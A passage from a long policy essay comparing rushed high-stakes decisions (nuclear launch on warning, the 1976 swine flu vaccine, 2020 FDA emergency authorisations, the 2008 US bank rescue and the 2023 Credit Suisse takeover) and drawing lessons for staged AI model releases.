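| Who could object? | The advisers, in time; Congress, too late | Anyone on the call, but without a veto |
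| When did it end? | On 20 November, although Kennedy had set no expiry date | Nobody can recall the missiles |
| Who answered for it? | Kennedy, while hiding the promise about Turkey | Possibly nobody, if the government did not survive |

Launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack fails most of the tests of a legitimate decision, however wise the president is. A reviewing body could do little afterwards, so the best remedy is to make such a launch unnecessary, with submarines that can survive a first strike, reliable sensors and advance notice of missile tests.

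### A peaceful ending is weak evidence

The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence that its decisions were made well, though people often cite it as a model, because a bad procedure can also end well. Suppose that a sound procedure leads to war in 5% of such crises and a reckless one in 30%, and that before the crisis each seemed equally likely to be in use. A peaceful ending would raise the probability that the procedure was sound only from 50% to 58%, while a war would lower it to 14%. Survivorship also weakens the evidence, because people can only study crises that left survivors. But many people would probably have survived a war in 1962, so the peaceful ending still counts for something.

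The archives contain more direct evidence that luck mattered. Robert Kennedy later said that his brother's advisers were able and dedicated, but that if six of them had been president, "the world might have been blown up". Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that the documents do not settle what President Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, recalled that Kennedy had approved a plan for the United Nations to propose the trade over Turkey as a last resort. If Rusk was right, Kennedy was more cautious than his public threats suggested. But he could not control the Soviet officers who fired at Anderson's plane.

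The details of a near miss are more useful than its outcome. In 1979 officers followed a procedure that required them to check the sensors directly, and the check exposed the mistake. NORAD then moved its software tests to a separate building so that a simulated attack could not appear on the live screens again. In 1983 the outcome depended much more on who was on duty. In 1995 the procedure for notifying Russia of a rocket launch failed, and Russia had to track the rocket to see where it went.

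## How did regulators authorise drugs and vaccines before the evidence was complete?

Governments usually have weeks rather than minutes to respond to an epidemic, and a virus does not react to what officials say. But a regulator may have to decide whether to offer people a medicine before anyone knows how well it works. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 45 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. In March 2020 it authorised a malaria drug that proved ineffective against Covid-19, and in December it authorised a very effective vaccine.

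### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 health officials in New Jersey sent virus samples from sick army recruits at Fort Dix to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Some of the samples contained a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died, and blood tests showed that the virus had infected more than 200 recruits.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, who was the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who worked on the programme, describe how it began. On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible, partly because people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Three days later a memo recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and running a campaign to give it, on the grounds that the government could "tolerate unnecessary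 health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, seven weeks after the first samples reached the CDC.

There was a good reason to hurry. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, which would have stopped them from making more vaccine for several months.

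Health workers began the injections in October and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases in total. In February a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

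### The decision that could have waited

Califano also commissioned a study of the programme from Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), *The Swine Flu Affair*. In its chapter *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had about two weeks to decide whether to make the vaccine, but months to decide whether to give it to people. Because Sencer presented both as one choice, the president and his staff had only two weeks to consider vaccinating 200 million people.

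The two decisions also differed in how easily the government could reverse them. If it had left a stockpile unused, it would have wasted some money, but it could not undo an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before vaccinating anyone. One of the vaccine advisers had proposed a stockpile at the March meeting.

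Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the flu would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. That fear was reasonable in March. Some state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated everyone within two months, but they said so afterwards and nobody had tested the claim. By October the fear was much weaker, because eight months had passed without another outbreak. A government that had kept the second decision open could have taken that into account.

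Neustadt and Fineberg also describe how Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained the committee's reasoning. He set out four possibilities, depending on whether the government ran a programme and whether a pandemic came. Public health would suffer avoidable harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme. In the threshold rule from decision theory, this amounts to assuming that a false alarm does no harm, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, justifies acting. The Guillain-Barré cases showed that a vaccination programme could do harm even if no pandemic came.

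Officials never said how likely a pandemic was. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, were proud of refusing to give a number. Neustadt and Fineberg think numbers would have helped, because experts who give different numbers have to explain why. If experts will not give numbers, officials can at least ask what evidence would justify changing course, and what they would do instead. Nobody had settled this in March, so when Ford reconsidered the programme in July, with a pandemic still possible and its probability still "unknown", he had no agreed reason to change it.

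The programme's monitoring for side effects worked well. The CDC had made it unusually thorough, which is how it noticed a risk as small as one in 100,000. Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed that risk. Officials stopped the vaccinations because, without an outbreak, there was no benefit to justify the risk.

### How emergency authorisation works

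After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a formal procedure for using unapproved medicines in an emergency, whose history FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) traces. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, sets out the steps in its guidance *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017):

1. The secretary of health, defence or homeland security finds that there is an emergency or threat of a kind listed in the law.
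2. The health secretary declares that it justifies emergency authorisations.
3. The FDA checks that the disease is serious, that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
4. The FDA attaches conditions. Where practicable, doctors and patients must receive a fact sheet, patients must hear that they can refuse, and someone must report serious side effects.
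5. The FDA publishes the authorisation with its reasons.
6. The FDA reviews the authorisation periodically and can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria.

A drug company seeking full approval must provide "substantial evidence" that its product works, which normally means well-controlled trials. Emergency authorisation requires only a reasonable belief, based on all the available evidence, that the product may work. The FDA can authorise a product within hours or days if it has already reviewed the data, so it encourages companies to send their data before an emergency begins.

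The procedure already does well on several of the five tests, because the law specifies the decision-makers, the evidence required and the grounds for revocation. Its weak point is that an authorisation has no fixed expiry date. It normally lasts as long as the health secretary's declaration, which has no fixed expiry date either.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. President Donald Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that requested the authorisation, later called it a compromise intended to "rein in" the administration's promotion of the drug, according to BioPharma Dive.

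The FDA had little evidence that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19 when it authorised them. Its memorandum explaining why it later revoked the authorisation (FDA, 2020) lists laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients that did not specify the comparison group, and a French report on 20 patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. Doctors had long experience of the drugs' side effects, and many were already prescribing them for COVID-19.

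Even in March, some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. When FDA scientists re-examined the laboratory studies, they concluded that the authorised doses would leave too little of the drug in the lungs to affect the virus, and that a high enough dose would be too toxic. Many other papers had predicted that the drug would work, but most relied on the methods and findings of the same flawed study, so they added little independent evidence.

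By late May the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine. The fact sheets made doctors responsible for reporting what happened to their patients, but the government had received reports on only 1,763 patients. Almost a third of them had died. There was no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the drug had helped or harmed them.

In Britain's RECOVERY trial, Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to receive hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to receive usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result ruled out a large benefit. The researchers stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the drug's authorisation ten days later.

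### How RECOVERY got an answer in ten weeks

The RECOVERY trial went from an idea to its first patients in nine days, according to Oxford Population Health, the university department that coordinated it. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that RECOVERY's designers borrowed from a 1980s heart attack trial that had minimised the work of enrolling each patient. Busy doctors could therefore take part without becoming researchers. A website assigned each patient to a treatment, and staff filled in a single follow-up form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days.

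The trial also tested several drugs at once against the same usual-care group, which needed fewer patients and less time than separate trials would have. The organisers could drop a drug or add another without starting a new trial. More than 1,000 people joined within 15 days and 10,000 within another five weeks, according to Gavi, an international vaccine organisation.

These numbers mattered because about a quarter of the patients died whatever treatment they received. With two groups of 20 patients, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in the death rate. In the much larger hydroxychloroquine comparison, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than three points.

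An independent committee looked at the results about every two weeks. The researchers could not see the results unless the committee judged the evidence strong enough to change treatment. This arrangement kept them from stopping early because of a chance result or continuing after the answer was clear. In June the British medicines regulator asked the committee to review the hydroxychloroquine data, and the trial stopped testing the drug the next day.

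The same trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the researchers announced this on 16 June, after comparing 6,425 patients. Gavi reports that the National Health Service recommended the drug within four hours. For a question like this, governments did not entirely have to choose between acting quickly and waiting for good evidence. The United States distributed over a thousand times as many courses of hydroxychloroquine as RECOVERY did and learned almost nothing from them.

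RECOVERY is still running. On 28 May 2026 its monitoring committee reviewed comparisons of three flu treatments and a comparison of dexamethasone with usual care in 1,930 patients with pneumonia (RECOVERY trial, 2026). If a new flu pandemic began tomorrow, the hospitals, software and committee would already be in place, which matters because even nine days is a long time when infections are doubling every three or four days.

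### Plasma and the missing 30 patients

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and contains antibodies against it. By August 2020 more than 70,000 Americans with COVID-19 had received the plasma through a programme with no untreated comparison group. Senior government scientists reportedly urged the FDA to wait for better evidence. On 22 August Trump accused people at the FDA of obstructing tests of vaccines and treatments. The next day, on the eve of the Republican convention, he announced that the FDA had authorised plasma.

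At the announcement, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. He had misunderstood a comparison between patients who received plasma with many antibodies and patients who received plasma with few. Within a week, 8.9% of the first group and 13.7% of the second had died. The first rate is 35% lower than the second, but the difference is about five patients in every 100. The comparison also did not directly show how either group would have done without plasma.

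Scientists objected, and the next day Hahn said that the criticism was "entirely justified". Correcting the number did not show whether plasma worked. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* describes a randomised trial at 177 British hospital organisations. Among more than 11,000 patients, 24% died in both the group assigned plasma and the group that was not. In February 2021 the FDA narrowed the authorisation to plasma with high levels of antibodies, given early in the illness.

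### The first vaccines

The FDA was stricter with vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take. In June 2020 it said a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. It then planned to require trials to follow half their participants for at least two months after the last dose. Serious vaccine side effects usually appear within about six weeks, as the Guillain-Barré cases did in 1976.

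The two-month rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The White House held up the guidance that contained it. On 6 October the FDA published the rule in documents for its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the guidance. Trump called the rule a "political hit job". Once the standard was public, officials could no longer lower it unnoticed.

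Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November. In a trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people given a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight given the vaccine. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases. On 10 December the FDA's advisers discussed the data in a meeting that anyone could watch online, and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some of the doubts were about 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise it by that evening or resign. Hahn disputed this, and by then the pressure could change the timing by only a few hours.

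The open procedure delayed the American authorisation. Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days earlier, and COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. But few doses were available at first, and people needed time to build up protection, so the delay caused far fewer than 2,000 deaths a day.

The American government had also separated the decision to make vaccines from the decision to use them, which Sencer had combined. It paid several companies to start making vaccines before their trials had finished, and left the FDA to decide on their use. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away.

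No trial of this size could have found a risk as rare as the one in 1976. Among about 22,000 vaccinated people, a side effect that strikes one in 100,000 would probably not appear at all. Regulators therefore had to monitor for such risks after authorisation. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million people. They lifted the pause after ten days, adding a warning, and later restricted the vaccine's use.

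### Did people trust a fast approval?

In September 2020, 62% of Americans surveyed by the health research organisation KFF worried that pressure from the Trump administration would make the FDA rush to approve a COVID-19 vaccine. In a Pew Research Center survey the same month, 78% worried more about approval moving too fast than too slowly. Only 51% said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated, down from 72% in May.

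By late November, the share of people in Pew's surveys who were willing to be vaccinated had recovered to 60%, and the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in the development process had risen from 65% to 75%. The FDA had published its two-month rule between the surveys, but the companies had also announced excellent trial results, which may well have mattered more. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people notice political pressure than that good procedure restores their confidence.

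### What happened to the authorisations

On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the emergency authorisations of the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax COVID vaccines. It replaced them with approvals for older people and for younger people at higher risk, with a minimum age of six months for Moderna's vaccine, five years for Pfizer's and 12 years for Novavax's. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the change online. Neither his department nor the FDA had issued a statement when RAPS published *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines*. The FDA had set out the narrower policy in a medical journal in May, without first asking its outside advisers to vote on it.

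In June 2025 Kennedy had also dismissed all 17 members of the separate committee that advises on who should receive vaccines. That committee had recommended the swine flu programme in 1976. The FDA's own vaccine advisers still meet, and in June 2026 they voted 9 to 0 for Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, as Kim reported in *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023* (2026).

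The declarations that allowed the COVID-19 authorisations have long outlasted the emergency. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the government will end the medical device declarations on 26 December 2026 and the drug declaration on 29 June 2027, more than seven years after it took effect. The long notice gives companies time to seek ordinary approval. The antiviral Paxlovid, for example, has full approval for certain adults but only emergency authorisation for adolescents, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

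Other emergencies have lasted even longer. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists a test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, that the agency first authorised in June 2013. The government is also still applying the power to new purposes. On 31 August 2026 the health secretary issued a declaration covering pain drugs for wounded soldiers, according to the Federal Register.

### Why did the three decisions of 2020 differ?

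| Test | Hydroxychloroquine | Plasma | Pfizer's vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The FDA, after the president had promoted the drug | The FDA, under public pressure from the president | The FDA, after a public vote by outside advisers |
| On what evidence? | Laboratory tests and small, weak studies | Comparisons between treated patients | A randomised trial of about 43,000 people |
| Who could object? | Officials in private; patients could refuse | Government scientists in private; patients could refuse | Advisers and the public, before the decision; patients could refuse |
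| When did it end? | After 11 weeks | The FDA narrowed it after five months and later revoked it | In August 2025, when narrower approval replaced it |
| Who answered for it? | The FDA, which published its reasons for the reversal | Hahn, who corrected his claim the next day | The FDA, which published its review |

All three products had to meet the same legal standard, so it cannot explain the differences. That standard, "may be effective", is vague enough to cover both a 20-patient report and a 43,000-person trial. For the vaccine, the FDA publicly committed to a much more exact standard before it saw the results. This gave it a reason to refuse a weak application, and the White House would have had to overrule that standard openly to get one authorised.

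Taking advice in public probably helped too. A public meeting about hydroxychloroquine might have exposed the problem with the doses, since the relevant studies had already been published, but many doctors believed in the drug at the time, so this is uncertain. The vaccine also worked extremely well, so its success does not prove that the procedure was responsible.

The power to revoke limited the damage from hydroxychloroquine, but the FDA also needed good evidence to justify revoking the drug's authorisation. Without the RECOVERY trial, it would have had to rely on weaker evidence, such as a randomised trial of 150 patients and 11 observational studies with inconsistent results. The events of 2025 show that when revocation is easy, a government can remove a good product as quickly as a bad one, whatever outside advisers think. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and hold a public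 meeting soon after a revocation would keep most of the speed.

### What is different about an AI model?

A drug stays the same after its trial, but a company may update an AI model every week, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next. An emergency authorisation for a model would therefore need to specify which changes require a new test, and testers would have to be as ready as the hospitals in the RECOVERY trial are.

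Patients can also refuse a drug, but if a model helps someone attack a water company, the people who drink the water had no choice about taking that risk. A fact sheet for the model's users doesn't protect those people, so somebody else has to represent their interests before the release.

The most important difference is that some AI releases cannot be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and keep using them. A regulator could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but could not recall the copies. So weak evidence might justify a month's trial with selected users, but it does not justify releasing the weights.

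A government can apply Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to AI by making separate decisions about training a model, offering it to a few testers, selling access to the public and releasing the weights. Each decision can have its own deadline and standard of evidence. Commercial rivalry may make the first three urgent, but the decision about releasing the weights can usually wait.

Some of the evidence could come from randomised trials that give half the volunteers access to the model and compare how far each half gets with a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. A trial like this could show within days whether the model gives ordinary users much help. It would be much worse at finding the one user in 100,000 who could do something terrible with the model, so the developer would still have to watch for such users after the release, as the CDC watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

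## Who answered for bank rescues agreed over a weekend?

A government that guarantees a bank's debts on a Sunday evening can't withdraw the guarantee on Tuesday without restarting the panic, whereas the FDA could revoke its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine when better evidence arrived. Officials made promises of this kind within days in the United States in 2008 and in Switzerland in 2023, and legislators in both countries found they had less control over the money than they had expected.

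### Why bank runs set hard deadlines

A bank lends money for years but lets depositors withdraw theirs at once. Suppose a bank has £10 million in cash and £95 million in loans, and owes its depositors £100 million. It owns £5 million more than it owes. But if it had to sell the loans this week, it might get only £75 million for them, so it could repay only £85 million and the last people in the queue would get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. Markets and most branches close at weekends, so officials usually have from Friday evening until trading resumes in Asia on Monday morning, which is still Sunday in Europe and America, to arrange a rescue.

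### A loan overnight, then a request for $700 billion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, was close to bankruptcy too. AIG had sold contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage investments. As those investments lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the banks that held the contracts could demand cash that AIG did not have.

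On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Section 13(3), added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, let the Fed lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the company could not borrow elsewhere and offered good enough security. In return, the government took a 79.9% stake in AIG. Congress had no vote, and its leaders heard about the loan that evening. When Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked whether the Fed had $85 billion, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke replied that it had $800 billion.

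On Saturday 20 September the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for authority to buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks could not sell. The sum was about 5% of the country's annual output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. The draft bill was less than three pages long. Section 8 provided that Paulson's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency" (US Treasury, 2008). The power to buy assets would have expired after two years.

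Section 8 did not become law. The Nation's *Is Paulson's Bailout Proposal Constitutional?* called it an unconstitutional power grab. Frank's proposal also ruled out court review, but Senator Chris Dodd's would have let courts overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, according to the ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits*. Congress adopted much of Dodd's approach but barred judges from halting most purchases unless the Treasury had violated the Constitution.

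The House of Representatives rejected the amended bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices had their worst day in two decades. The Senate added tax cuts and higher deposit insurance and passed its version on 1 October. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day, 13 days after Paulson's request. The first defeat did little to improve the safeguards, most of which were already in the rejected bill. Members who changed their votes did so more because of the fall in share prices and the tax cuts than because of changes to the safeguards.

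### Did buying bank shares break the bargain?

The new law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and legislators had heard for two weeks that it would buy bad mortgage assets. On 13 October Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to sell shares to the government instead. The next day he announced the Treasury would spend $250 billion on bank shares. On 12 November he said the Treasury would not buy the bad assets.

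The change was legal, but only because Congress had widened Paulson's powers. The original draft covered mortgages and investments based on them, as HousingWire's *Full text of Treasury's proposal* shows. The final act also covered any other financial instrument that Paulson, after consulting Bernanke, considered necessary for financial stability, as long as he notified Congress. During the negotiations, the Heritage Foundation had warned in *An Initial Review of the Bailout Agreement* that the text did not narrow the secretary's discretion.

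The Treasury had good reasons for the change. Nobody had found a quick way to price the bad assets, and a dollar of new capital can support several dollars of lending. Some legislators had wanted the government to buy shares. But others had voted for the act partly because the Treasury would own mortgages and could ease the terms for struggling homeowners. Once the Treasury bought shares instead, it had no mortgages to ease. Paulson followed the text of the law but broke the bargain those legislators thought they had made.

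Congress had kept one useful check by releasing the money in stages. The Treasury could not use the last $350 billion until the president had asked for it and Congress had had 15 days to object. Legislators could at least consider how the Treasury had spent the first half before deciding on the second. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money, so the House's later vote to block it had no effect. The check was still weak, because stopping the money would have required both chambers and probably enough votes to override a veto.

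### Who watched the money?

The act gave four bodies the job of overseeing the programme.

| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Board | Five senior officials, including Paulson and Bernanke | Review the programme and recommend changes |
| Congressional Oversight Panel | Five people chosen by leaders of both parties in Congress | Hold hearings, obtain official data and publish monthly reports |
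| Special Inspector General | One official whom the Senate had to confirm, with a staff of auditors and investigators | Demand documents by subpoena and investigate crimes |
| Government Accountability Office | Congress's permanent auditors | Inspect the accounts and report at least every 60 days |

Paulson sat on the first of these bodies, so it was a poor check on him. The others were more independent. In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by the law professor Elizabeth Warren, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. Paulson had assured the public that the government was paying roughly what they were worth.

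The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, investigated how the money for AIG was used. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had arranged to settle many of AIG's contracts. Its officials asked eight banks to accept less than they were owed. Only UBS offered a discount, of 2%, and only if the others did the same. The banks received the full value, about $62 billion, including collateral they already held. AIG did not publish their names until March 2009, after pressure from Congress. The investigation established who had benefited but couldn't recover the money.

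None of the four bodies could stop a payment, and the Treasury often ignored their advice. Barofsky asked it to make every bank report how it used the money. The Treasury refused at first, arguing that one dollar can't be told from another, so he wrote to more than 360 banks himself, and most answered. The overseers also failed to fix the Treasury's programme for homeowners, which was meant to help three to four million families keep their homes. In December 2010 the panel estimated that it would prevent only 700,000 to 800,000 foreclosures.

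The final bill was much smaller than $700 billion. The Treasury paid out about $443 billion and lost about $31 billion, roughly the amount it spent on housing aid, which it never expected to get back. It made a profit on the banks and a loss on the car companies. The government's help for AIG, most of it from the Fed, peaked at $182 billion in commitments, and the government made a profit of almost $23 billion on it. Those figures do not prove that taxpayers got a fair deal at the start, because a lender can be repaid in full and still have charged too little for the risk.

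### AIG's shareholders go to court

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder headed by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for taking most of the company. In June 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act had allowed the Fed to lend to AIG and charge interest but not to take its shares. Starr had wanted at least $25 billion but received nothing, because the judge found that the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

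In May 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling that the Fed had acted illegally. It held that any claim belonged to AIG itself, so Starr had no right to bring one, and AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, so nearly ten years after the loan, the courts had given no binding answer on whether the Fed could take the shares.

### Narrower lending powers

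Without waiting for the courts, Congress restricted section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis. The Fed can now lend to non-banks in an emergency only through a programme open to a broad group of borrowers, which its rules define as at least five eligible companies. The Treasury secretary has to approve the programme first. The Fed may not lend to insolvent companies or design a programme to save a single failing one, and it has to report to Congress within seven days of authorising a loan.

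The AIG loan would be illegal under these new rules. They make favouritism harder, but Bernanke and other officials from 2008 have warned that they could also do harm if the collapse of a single company threatened everybody else. The rules leave such a company to other laws, and regulators used one of those in March 2023.

On Thursday 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance, and many belonged to technology companies that needed the money to pay their staff. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handles failed banks, normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, so uninsured depositors often lose money.

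A 1991 law contains an exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend using it, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. Both boards and the secretary did so by Sunday evening for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in New York. Depositors got all their money back, and shareholders lost their investment. The FDIC charged other banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, which it first estimated at about $16 billion.

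Several bodies can therefore each hold a veto and still decide in a weekend. But their three assessments aren't independent if everybody relies on the same withdrawal figures and the same forecast of panic. None of the bodies represented the smaller banks' customers, who might have asked why the insurance limit no longer applied to technology companies. The Fed published a critical review of its own supervision seven weeks later, and Congress's auditors published a review the same day.

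### Five days in Bern

A week later, Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was running out of money. It had lost customers' trust after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss parliament later set up an inquiry, the PUK, which held 79 hearings and reviewed internal documents from the government and the bank. Its December 2024 report gives an unusually detailed account of a rushed decision.

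On the morning of Wednesday 15 March 2023, the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said it would not invest any more. By noon the finance ministry, the central bank and FINMA, the financial regulator, had agreed they needed a solution by Sunday evening. They invited UBS, the largest Swiss bank, to take over Credit Suisse.

On Thursday, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, used its constitutional powers to pass an emergency ordinance that let the central bank lend Credit Suisse far more, partly with a state guarantee. The ordinance took effect at 7 p.m., but the government did not publish it until Sunday. Keeping the bank's condition secret may have slowed the run, but it also meant that people could not read a law already in force.

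On Saturday UBS offered 1 billion francs for Credit Suisse, which called the terms unacceptable, so the authorities increased their guarantees and UBS eventually paid 3 billion. The government changed the ordinance on Sunday so that neither bank's shareholders could vote on the deal. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and 100 billion francs of central bank loans. In all, the state and the central bank made 257 billion francs available. Credit Suisse did not use all of it. UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023, and the government lost nothing on them.

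The inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the crisis. Between 2010 and 2022 the bank lost 33.7 billion francs and awarded 39.8 billion francs in bonuses and other variable pay. The inquiry judged the takeover appropriate in the circumstances, and the Federal Council welcomed that verdict.

But officials had lost a lot of time before March. International standard-setters had recommended a state guarantee for emergency bank loans in 2016, and the central bank and FINMA had been asking for one since at least 2018, but the government agreed only the outline of a law in 2022. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs that October. Ministers then received mostly oral briefings, because the finance minister feared leaks. Officials began estimating the economic costs of each option in January 2023, but the full Federal Council first heard about them on 18 March, the day before it decided.

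Nobody took minutes at the main crisis group's meetings from 17 to 19 March. The inquiry found this understandable, but the lack of minutes made the decisions harder to reconstruct. Officials had also prepared a restructuring and a temporary nationalisation, and the inquiry could not establish which they would have chosen if UBS had refused. It warned that when several authorities act together, it may be unclear who is ultimately responsible. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it remained even though the inquiry had access to the files and spent 18 months on the case.

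### Parliament says no after the money is promised

The government did ask some legislators first. A finance delegation drawn from both chambers can approve urgent spending on parliament's behalf. It met that Sunday and told the finance ministry at 5.47 p.m. that it had approved both guarantees. The government then signed binding commitments.

When the full parliament met in April, the upper house approved the guarantees, but the lower house rejected them after a debate that lasted until about one in the morning (Ackermann, Del Priore and colleagues 2025, in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). The upper house offered a compromise the next day, and the lower house rejected the package again, by 103 votes to 71. Newspapers called the rejection a slap in the face for the government. The guarantees stayed in force because the delegation had already approved them.

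Legislators could still have attached conditions to the money. The upper house wanted the government to examine whether it could sue Credit Suisse's managers and how to make large banks less risky. The lower house rejected the whole package, including those conditions, which some of its members thought too weak to be worth having.

A legislature's power to refuse ratification means little once other people have relied on the promise. The same would be true if a government promised over a weekend to compensate a company for shutting down its data centres. The government can keep the legislature's vote meaningful by making the first commitment small or short, as Congress did when it divided the $700 billion. That would have been difficult for Credit Suisse, because UBS was unlikely to buy the bank with a guarantee that might lapse in April. The Swiss delegation was therefore the more important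 check, but it had only one day and had to rely largely on the government's account.

### Bondholders, shareholders and bonuses

The rescue also wiped out AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. These bonds pay more interest than ordinary bonds because the bank can write them off under conditions set out in the contract. On the Sunday of the takeover, the government added Article 5a to its ordinance, allowing FINMA to order a write-off, and FINMA did so the same day. These bondholders got nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose everything first, shared the three billion francs.

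About 3,000 bondholders went to court. According to DLA Piper (2025), FINMA argued that its order was a political act of state security that no court could review. Accepting this argument would have had much the same effect as Paulson's section 8, without a legislature having voted for it. The Federal Administrative Court rejected the argument and on 1 October 2025 revoked the order in a test case. According to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the contractual conditions for a write-off had not arisen. The court also found that the order seriously interfered with property rights without a clear legal basis, and that Article 5a was itself unconstitutional.

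The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back. Chervet and Schank (2026), in *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat*, report that law journals have criticised the ruling as far too formalistic. The inquiry also found that a concession FINMA granted in 2017 had made the capital of Credit Suisse's parent bank look stronger than it was. Without the concession, the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by late 2022, well below the legal minimum. FINMA can't easily use that weakness as an argument against people who relied on the published figures, because it granted the concession itself.

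FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, more than three and a half years after the write-off (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). In July 2026 a New York appeals court rejected the bondholders' case against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

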